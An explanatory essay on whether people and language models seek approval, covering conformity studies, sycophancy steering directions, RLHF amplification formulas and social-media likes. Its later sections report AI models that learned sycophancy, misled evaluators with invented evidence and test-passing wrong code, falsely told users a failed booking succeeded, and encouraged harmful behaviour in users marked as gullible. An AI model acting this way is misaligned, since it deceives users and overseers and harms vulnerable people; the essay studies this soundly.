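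To measure the drift, Overgaauw and colleagues had 32 other people rate the faces twice without seeing any group ratings. A face rated one point above average the first time was rated about half a point lower the second time. After the researchers subtracted this drift, the women's ratings on the eight-point scale still rose by 0.13 points when the group's rating was higher and fell by 0.09 when it was lower. So people do conform in these experiments, but much less than the raw changes might suggest.

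### Reward against imitation

If agreeing with others is rewarding in the way money is, people should come to value whatever is present when they agree, just as gamblers come to value casino chips because they stand for money. Mauter and Liljeholm used this principle to test the reward account without a brain scanner.

Participants played an online gambling game in groups of three. In each round, all three chose between the same two abstract shapes, then saw one another's choices and the payoff of each shape. The payoffs for both shapes came from the same distribution, so nobody could learn which was better by watching the others. The background then changed colour to show whether the player had won and what the others had chosen. One colour, for example, meant that the player had won and both others had chosen the same shape as her.

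The researchers fitted competing models of how players learned. In the social-reward model, agreement counts as extra money:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\$(s') + \gamma\,c(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Here $\$(s')$ is the payoff, $c(s')$ is the number of other players who made the same choice, and $\gamma$ is how much the player values each one's agreement. In the imitation model, money is the only reward, and a separate adjustment with its own learning rate pushes the player towards whatever the others chose.

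Both models predict that people will sometimes stick with a losing shape because others chose it. In the first study, the 119 players were slightly more likely to choose a losing shape again if everyone else had picked it than if no one else had. But only the social-reward model predicts that players will come to like the colours associated with agreement.

In the first study, players came to find colours more pleasant if they had accompanied wins, but not if they had accompanied agreement. When the researchers offered new shapes on two coloured backgrounds, players did not prefer the agreement colour to the dissent colour. A second study with 240 people found no such preference either, even among those playing for a charity of their choice. These results are evidence against both pleasure in agreement and discomfort at dissent, since either should have made the dissent colours less attractive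 by comparison.

The imitation model also fitted the choices better than the social-reward model. It scored better alone than with social reward added for 89 of 119 players in the first study and 190 of 240 in the second, partly because the scoring penalises each extra parameter.

The colour test might have missed a modest reward from agreement, though. In the second study, players preferred the colours of wins to those of losses only when both of the others had chosen differently. When all three had agreed, even winning money produced no detectable preference. Mauter and Liljeholm reply that a reward from agreement should still have appeared in the losing rounds. They suspect that agreement made being right less pleasurable.

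Liljeholm's laboratory had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2019) taught 30 students the odds on a set of slots that paid imaginary dollars, then showed them which slots previous gamblers had supposedly chosen. When two slots paid equally well, the students picked the more popular one 66% of the time. They were also more willing to accept worse odds if the majority had. In the researchers' model, agreeing with a full majority was worth about 39 imaginary cents to the average student, though the amount varied widely between students.

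In a second experiment, another 30 students watched some gamblers who always sided with the majority and others who never did. They rated the conformists' likability at 6.2 to 6.9 out of 10 and the dissenters' at 3.7 to 3.9, and later tended to follow the conformists' advice. In this experiment, the value of agreement did seem to transfer to the gamblers who agreed with the majority.

Several differences might explain the conflict. The students saw the majority's choice before making their own and got no feedback on payoffs, so they may have treated popularity as evidence despite knowing the odds, as Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge. They were also judging people, and we may like an agreeable person for reasons that don't apply to a colour. The 2026 game used real money, and the other players' choices gave no information about payoffs. Its results can't be generalised to all conformity, but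 it is the cleaner test of whether agreement among strangers is rewarding.

Players could not win praise by choosing a shape, so the game provides little evidence about how much the friend enjoys getting a smile. Imitation could still explain part of what he did. If everyone at the table is calling the plan wonderful, he may say so too without expecting any pleasure from it.

### People who differ

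Another way to look for an innate drive is to study people whose social lives are unusual from early on, or who seem to care less about what others think. For this purpose, Overgaauw and colleagues chose their 42 women from 1,057 who had filled in a questionnaire on psychopathic traits such as ruthlessness, coldness and a readiness to manipulate. They picked women who scored in the highest or lowest quarter, and expected the high scorers to conform less.

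The two groups conformed about equally. Their brain activity differed somewhat in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, but the follow-up comparisons were not statistically significant. The participants were all healthy young women whom the researchers describe as high-functioning university students, so the result may not hold for people with severe psychopathy. Overgaauw and colleagues suggest that low scorers may have conformed because they wanted to belong, and high scorers because they wanted to manipulate others or avoid standing out.

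A study of autistic children tests flattery more directly. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé (2012) asked children with and without autism to rate some pictures. An experimenter then said she had drawn one of them, and the children could rate it again in front of her. Children without autism raised their ratings, while autistic children did not. Because each child rated the picture before learning who drew it, the increase is a fairly good measure of how much the child raised the rating for her benefit.

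The autistic children's candour has two main explanations. Chevallier and colleagues favour weaker social motivation, which would make the children less eager to please. Izuma and colleagues propose instead that autistic people have trouble representing what others think of them, as *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* explains. A child could then want approval and still not realise that a higher rating would earn it. Some autistic adolescents and adults do manage their reputations, so neither explanation can apply to everyone.

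People with Williams syndrome are missing a small stretch of chromosome 7, and many are unusually friendly towards strangers. Since the cause is genetic, the condition is good evidence that genes can affect sociability. But being eager to meet people isn't the same as wanting their approval, and a very friendly child might still tell an artist that her drawing is bad.

Even a clear genetic effect on flattery wouldn't show that the genome contains a drive for approval. Genes might instead affect how well a child reads faces or how much attention she pays to them, and so how many chances she has to learn what pleases people. They might also affect how other people treat her. We can learn even less about origins from adults' questionnaire scores, because by then genes and experience have interacted for about twenty years.

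Brain scans of adults have the same limitation. Praise and money activate overlapping parts of the striatum, but this doesn't show that approval is a basic reward, as is sometimes assumed. People learn to value money because of what it brings, and they could learn to value approval in the same way. Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that agreement, too, might have become pleasant through its long association with success.

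### Directions for agreement and praise

Researchers can inspect a language model far more closely than a brain. The model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can record all of these numbers, then run the same prompt again with some of them changed.

A common method is to look for a direction, which is a pattern of change across these numbers. Suppose a model had only two activations. They average (3, 1) when it accepts a user's false claim and (1, 1) when it doesn't. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, 0), so the direction for accepting false claims runs along the first number. Researchers can then steer the model by adding some multiple of the direction to its activations:

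$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should increase the behaviour, and a negative $\alpha$ should reduce it.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method to ask whether agreement and praise share a mechanism. They built short exchanges about arithmetic and simple facts, using only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. In one, the user says 18 − 12 is 5. Agreeing with this counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who correctly says 6 counts as genuine agreement. They also added compliments to some of the answers, such as telling the user he was brilliant.

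In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in the early layers. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, was about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. The early layers therefore appear to represent that the answer matches the user's claim, and later layers also represent whether the claim is true.

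Steering the model led to the same conclusion. Pushing it along the direction for sycophantic agreement made it accept more false claims, with little effect on genuine agreement or praise. Pushing it along the praise direction made it give more compliments but barely changed what it agreed with. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. So if a developer stops a chatbot from accepting a false rent figure, it may still call the plan brilliant.

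The simple exchanges allowed clean measurements, but they limit what can be concluded from the steering results. The model could already answer the questions correctly and almost never agreed with a false claim before the researchers intervened, so steering created sycophancy more than it controlled existing sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues also leave open how their directions relate to honesty and deception. The difference between the two kinds of agreement in later layers might partly be a general signal that a statement is false.

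*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a classifier trained to recognise sycophancy about facts also recognises sycophancy about opinions. If both kinds used the same direction in the model's activations, the classifier should transfer easily. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) starts from answers with different degrees of sycophancy and keeps only the internal features that strengthen as sycophancy increases. Steering the model with these features reduced sycophancy more than the standard methods used for comparison.

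### Reading a behaviour and controlling it

Finding a direction doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect sycophancy in each of several parts of a model, but steering worked only through a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the middle layers. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophantic and factual agreement were easy to tell apart in the activations, but steering along a single direction computed from both didn't affect one more than the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a separate direction for each, which may be why their steering was more selective.

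In some models the method fails. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction that makes models give in when a user objects, and found none that could be used. It also summarises an experiment in which researchers steered models towards personas marked by doubt or scrutiny. This achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that they got from a direction built for sycophancy itself, even though the persona directions were largely unrelated to that direction. Changing a behaviour by intervening on something therefore doesn't prove that it usually causes the behaviour. Similarly, the magnetic pulses reduced conformity without showing what the medial frontal cortex was doing.

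Interpreting model activations can also involve a version of reverse inference. Researchers name a direction after the examples they used to find it, and those examples may differ in more than one way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) computes a direction by comparing prompts that contain a user's wrong suggestion with neutral prompts. That direction might represent a wish to agree, but it might equally represent the presence of a suggested answer. In that case, the model could be treating the suggestion as evidence, which would make its behaviour closer to informational conformity.

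### Why a direction is not a desire

If shifting a model's activations along a particular direction reliably changes how often it flatters people, the model has a disposition to flatter that researchers can control. This alone doesn't show that the model wants approval, since a doctor can reliably make a patient kick by tapping their knee, even though the patient has no desire to kick. We would expect a desire for approval to guide different behaviours towards winning approval, and to change those behaviours when they stop working.

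Vennemeyer and colleagues show that a model can produce praise and agreement separately, but this is weak evidence against a common aim behind them. It leaves open whether something earlier in the computation sometimes triggers both. Similarly, a person who wants to be liked uses different muscles to smile and to nod, and researchers who measured only the muscles would find two independent systems.

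A sycophancy direction also doesn't do what reward does in a brain. If Klucharev and colleagues are right, the drop in nucleus accumbens activity helps change what the person does next time. A chatbot's reward comes from outside the language model and only during training, so its activations during a conversation may reflect that training but don't reinforce anything.

A better test would use people who like different things. Most users may enjoy agreement, but a researcher could tell the model that one user loves having her plans criticised. A model that had only learned to agree would still agree with her, whereas one that sought approval would criticise her plan. The researcher could then look for a direction in the model's activations that tracked how pleased each user was likely to be, and weaken it. If the model became less agreeable with users who enjoy agreement and less critical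 with her, that would be much better evidence of something like a desire for approval than finding a direction for flattery alone.

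## What training on ratings does to a model

The usual explanation for why models flatter is that people like to hear their own views, raters are people, and developers train models to produce answers that raters like. Sharma and colleagues tested each step of this explanation in 2023 and found that most held only in part.

### What the raters chose

The researchers first measured the behaviour in five assistants that are now several generations old: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta. When users asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When a user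 asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also repeated users' errors. Claude 2 could name John Donne as the author of a poem, but it credited the imagery to Sylvia Plath if the user had.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published data on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from the features:

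$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they have the same amount, while $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters cared about that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

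Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, but the effect was small. With the other features equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured other qualities, including truthfulness, and the ranking of the features depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

Raters might also choose a flattering answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and another that explained the mistake. Crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging somebody else's belief and had no internet access, so their mistakes more likely came from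 ignorance than from vanity.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the helpful correction 45% of the time. It also scored agreeing answers above bare denials, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", in 95% of cases, but that figure overstates the problem because such denials explain nothing.

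The effect of optimising answers against this reward model depended on the method. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N from 1 to 32 made the chosen answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat wrong attributions and to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes.

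Without any retraining, the reward model picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with a user's request for truthful ones. It evidently contained information about which answers were truthful but gave that information too little weight by default. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so the ratings used at that stage can't explain all of the behaviour.

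### How a mild preference grows

As the example of praise and the rent warning showed, a moderate preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the general conditions from the same training objective, which has an exact solution. Training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

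$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

The paper uses $\beta$ for the strength of optimisation. This is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient that the standard RLHF formula also calls $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ in the paper means a weaker penalty.

Now let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The starting agreement rate is the average of $A$, or $\mathbb{E}[A]$. After training it is $\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting one from the other gives the change:

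$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than the rest, and in that case training makes agreement more common. If $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$ and $Z$ is close to 1, so the formula becomes

$$\Delta \approx \beta\operatorname{Cov}(A,r)=\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

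where $p$ is the starting agreement rate and the last bracket is the gap between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose a chatbot accepts a false rent figure in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Accepting the figure gets a reward of 1, correcting it gets 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Training multiplies the agreeing share by $e$, which gives about 0.82, and leaves the correcting share at 0.70. The total is now 1.52, so agreement makes up about 54% of answers. The approximation gives 51%, but it becomes inaccurate under strong optimisation. At $\beta=4$, it gives an impossible 114%, while the exact answer is 96%.

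A reward gap of 1 means raters choose agreement 73% of the time. A rate of 56%, which is roughly as strong as the strongest preferences in Sharma and colleagues' data, corresponds to a gap of about 0.24. With that smaller gap, training at $\beta=1$ would raise agreement from 30% to 35%, while training at $\beta=4$ would raise it to 53%.

Stronger optimisation can also reverse the effect, because exponential weighting boosts the highest-reward answers most. Suppose again that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 90% are dull and get 0, and 10% are excellent and get 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, so weak optimisation increases it, from 30% to 34% at $\beta=0.5$. But agreement falls to 29% at $\beta=1$ and 7% at $\beta=2$, as the excellent corrections become more common. A similar effect may help explain why optimising against Claude 2's reward model reduced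 some kinds of sycophancy and increased others.

The paper shows that the reward gap between agreement and correction depends on the average log-odds of raters' preferences, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the chance that a given agreeing answer beats a given correction. This can favor correction even when agreement wins more often overall. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model scores it slightly lower than correction. Raters who generally like agreement but strongly dislike its worst examples can therefore train a reward model to discourage it.

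Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The paper conjectures that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers. If so, feedback from users who press a thumbs-up button on replies to their own questions would produce more sycophancy than ratings from hired workers.

The derivation assumes idealised training, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. The link between raters and rewards also requires the raters' choices to fit the Bradley–Terry formula reasonably well. The paper constructs a case in which they don't, and the fitted rewards favour correction even though raters lean towards agreement.

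The paper also tested three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, a language model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on about 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling from a separate model chose sycophantic answers more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Both results match the theory. One model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

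These reward models gave correction the higher reward on most questions, so they didn't consistently favour agreement. The measured gaps may also partly reflect style, because the model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, and the instructions to support the user may have made its tone more encouraging. Some of the reward might then be for warmth, which would complicate the paper's proposed remedy, a penalty for agreement.

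### Where in training models start giving in

The formula takes the starting model as given. Yao and colleagues compared checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters to study where the starting tendency comes from. For OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, they had published versions from after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation, as well as the final release. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, they had only the base model and the final release.

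Whether a suggestion changes a model's answer depends on both how strongly the suggestion affects the model and how sure the model was to begin with. The model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested answer. If it gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is ln 8, or about 2.1. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged. Another model, at 50% and 25%, has a lead of only 0.7, so the same reduction changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, even though the suggestion reduced both leads by the same amount.

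Post-training made the lead two to twenty times larger, depending on the model and the dataset, though accuracy mostly rose by only a few points. The finished models changed fewer answers when a suggestion came with the question because their leads were larger, not because they gave the suggestion less weight. The larger leads also make it harder for a correct suggestion to fix a wrong answer.

Much of a suggestion's effect didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which answer is right, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Some of what looks like deference may therefore have little to do with approval and instead be priming, in which mentioning a letter makes the model more likely to produce it.

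The models behaved quite differently once they had given an answer. The table covers only questions that they got right on their own.

| What the user does | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a wrong answer with the question | Generally change more answers than their post-trained versions | Switch to it on 12–52% of questions |
| Suggests a wrong answer after the model has replied | Mistral holds firm when certain; Llama 3.1 gives up about half its answers however certain it was | Switch to it on 61–100% of questions |
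| Objects without naming another answer | Mostly abandon 20% of answers or fewer, and hardly any of the firmest | Final releases abandon over half of the loosest answers and 6–52% of the firmest |

When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as weakly held ones. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at each stage after pretraining. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's view as evidence should need stronger evidence to abandon an answer it was sure of. The released Qwen2.5 did resist more when it was sure, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't have to make a model give up firm answers as readily as weak ones.

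During supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 model families both became more likely to give in when a user objected without giving a reason. Tülu 3 gave in most after this stage, and preference optimisation then reduced the problem, whereas OLMo-2 got worse at each stage.

The evidence for a claim about training stages is limited. Only two model families had intermediate checkpoints, and the OLMo-2 base model couldn't be used as a baseline for the conversational test because it stopped answering with a letter. The tests also used single-letter answers from models that didn't reason first, and the conversations ended after one reply from the user. An assistant that reasons before answering or faces repeated objections might behave differently.

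### Ratings or imitation

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of those tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, while OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Wei and colleagues found that Google's large base models were sycophantic and that instruction tuning made them more so.

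Yao and colleagues think much of the dispute arose because researchers were measuring different behaviours. Researchers who put an opinion in the prompt tended to find that base models followed it, while those who objected to a model's answer tended to find that sycophancy grew with post-training. This explains some of the conflict, but not why nostalgebraist got a different result from Perez and colleagues using the same kind of test. It is more likely that the base models in those two studies differed, perhaps because of their training data.

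Even studies of the same behaviour conflict. In work that Yao and colleagues review, Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers when challenged. Blank and colleagues, however, found that yielding grows mainly during preference training. Base models aren't designed for conversation, so their results may depend heavily on how researchers set up the conversation.

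It might seem that better data would eventually divide the blame, with so many points of sycophancy due to ratings and so many due to imitation. The amplification formula suggests otherwise. In terms of odds, training on rewards multiplies whatever tendency was there before:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ within each group of answers. In the earlier example, the multiplier is $e$, about 2.7, which raises a model that starts at 30% agreement to 54%, but one that starts at 1% to only 2.7%. The raters are identical in both cases, and most of the difference comes from what the model had learned before training on their ratings.

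For small open models and factual questions, the largest change seems to come from supervised fine-tuning or from the instruction-style text used just before it. The checkpoint results from Huang and Cai and from Yang and colleagues also suggest this, though the fine-tuning text may reflect earlier raters' preferences.

The evidence is more limited for large commercial assistants. Claude 2's training record shows that the model was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning and became more so during it, but Claude 2 is an old model. Most of the tests also measure factual agreement rather than praise, and a model can produce either one without the other. A chatbot could learn from its fine-tuning examples to give in to users on facts, and still learn from its raters to call a bakery plan brilliant.

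### Answers that look right

Raters often have no opinion for a model to echo, such as when they are checking a program or an answer about a long document they have only skimmed. A model can still win their approval even when its output is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this by comparing what people accepted with what was correct.

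In the main experiment, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The official answers came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit. The freelancers' verdict is therefore much like momentary approval, while the panel's is closer to endorsement.

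The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In a separate experiment, ten students had ten minutes to check programs written by another small model. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but people accepted more of the answers after it.

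| Task and source of reward | Rise in acceptance (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

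The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column shows how much more convincing its wrong answers became. After training with the first reward model, the freelancers were wrong more than half the time.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and some were wrong but passed every test the students wrote. The equivalent in the bakery example would be a tidy cash-flow table with the wrong rent.

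The programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings than the two question-answering results, which used reward models trained on human judgements. No one had enough ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, they had seen that people mostly check code with a few simple tests, and the substitute matched the students' judgements fairly well. Still, a model trained to pass two easy tests could be expected to write programs that pass easy tests.

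Readers also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. With an hour, they might have caught most of the invented evidence. But commercial raters and ordinary users are often in a hurry too, and a model trained on their judgments learns from what they had time to notice.

### Different answers for different users

Friends who want to be liked learn what each person enjoys hearing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training can produce something similar in a model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant to make the highest-rated answers more likely and the lowest-rated ones less likely, then used the new version in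 the next round. The assistant had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant sometimes claimed that the booking had worked, sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather, and sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, users were considering doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.

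In conversations modelled on therapy, most of the simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. The background text for that minority included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the other users appropriate advice.

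An average over all users would hardly show such a change. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes did better. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and, separately, using another language model to filter out harmful conversations. Both measures helped only in some cases, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

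These users were much easier to tell apart than real ones. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined both the hints in the background text and the matching ratings, so the assistant had a reliable clue to what each user would reward. They also acknowledge that the setting in which users considered trying something harmful was unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful option. The experiment shows that training can find such a pattern if one exists, even a rare one. It doesn't show how many real users reward harmful encouragement, or how clearly their messages identify them.

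### A habit or an aim

The booking assistant had three ways of avoiding a bad rating: lying, changing the subject and raising doubts about the weather. A person who did all three would clearly have an ulterior motive, so it is tempting to describe the assistant as wanting good ratings.

A habit links a kind of situation to a kind of response, such as encouraging people who sound dependent, whereas behaviour that serves an aim should change when it stops achieving that aim. The training that Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues used would reward either one, because the reward depended on how people or their stand-ins responded to an answer, not on why the model gave it.

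The three tactics in the booking task are therefore weak evidence of an aim. The assistant may have tried each one by chance, after which good ratings made all three more common. Its different treatment of gullible users is also weak evidence, because it had received feedback from both gullible users and others and could have learned a rule for each group without any general notion of what pleases people. The invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment doesn't require a plan to deceive either, since the training would have favoured convincing arguments whether or not anything in the model represented them as false.

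Models' own explanations are not conclusive evidence of how they choose what to say. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a scratchpad and told them it was hidden. Some of the notes were consistent with a strategy of manipulating the user, but more often the models used distorted reasoning to justify whatever training had rewarded. The models hadn't written such notes during training, so the notes look more like excuses made up afterwards than a record of how the models choose.

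Wen and colleagues also tried to detect deception from a model's activations. The detector they used had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on their own models. These models may have had no intention to deceive, or the detector may have learned to recognise only the trigger or training method used in the earlier experiment.

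The compliance that Yao and colleagues measured is also ambiguous, because someone who gives in out of habit and someone determined to please the user would both ignore how certain they were.

Researchers could adapt the test with a user who loves criticism to these models. After training, they could introduce users who sound dependent on the chatbot but are plainly delighted when it tells them to slow down. A model that had only a habit of encouraging such users would continue, while one that aimed at approval would switch to caution, provided it could tell what they liked. A model that aimed at approval would also be harder to catch with a fixed set of test questions, since it would give whatever answers the testers seemed to want.

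## Approval outside the laboratory: likes, executives and GPT-4o

Most of the experiments on people described so far lasted an hour or less and involved strangers, and Williams and colleagues trained their assistant on simulated users. Outside the laboratory, people learn from approval for years, and it often comes from others who can help or hurt them. The evidence there is messier, but it covers settings that no experimenter could create, including social media, company boardrooms and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

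### Likes and the timing of posts

A like is probably the closest thing in ordinary life to the score a reward model gives an answer. Someone posts a photograph, other people judge it, and the site shows how many liked it. If likes are a reward, people should respond to them much as animals respond to food.

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram. The others belonged to forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where fewer people post for money. The prediction came from laboratory experiments in which animals press levers for food. When pressing brings in food at a higher rate, an animal waits less between presses, because it misses more food with every idle minute. The researchers treated each post as a lever press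 and measured the time until the next one.

Their model weighs two costs. Posting again soon takes effort, while waiting means going without likes. A simple formula with the same two parts is

$$\text{cost}(\tau)=\frac{C}{\tau}+\bar R\,\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the gap between posts, $C$ is how much the effort bothers the person and $\bar R$ is the average rate of reward. The best gap is $\tau=\sqrt{C/\bar R}$. With time in days, someone with $C=4$ and $\bar R=1$ should post every two days. If likes start arriving at four times the rate, she should post every day. In the researchers' model, she adjusts her waiting time after each post instead of solving this equation. The adjustment depends on whether the likes were better or worse than she had come to expect.

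For about 70% of Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model that assumed a fixed posting habit. People waited about 18% less time between posts, a reduction of roughly eight hours, when their estimated reward rate was high by their own standards than when it was low. In the three forums, the difference was 8%, 16% and 18%. One group of users hardly responded to likes, and people with many followers seemed to value each like less.

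Timing alone can't show that the likes caused the posting. In spring, a gardener has more to photograph and other gardeners may visit the forum more often, so posts and likes could rise together. The researchers adjusted for the weekday and how many times the person had posted before, but that wouldn't remove a seasonal effect.

They therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes, to what they thought was an audience of other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varying between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. Because the researchers set the number of likes, this is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, though only over 25 minutes. It doesn't show why. People may post more because they enjoy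 being liked, or because they take the likes as a sign that their memes are funny.

### Likes and what people say

The friend's problem in the bakery example was what he said, not how often he spoke. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied whether likes and shares change what people post. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about an airline that dragged a passenger off an overbooked plane.

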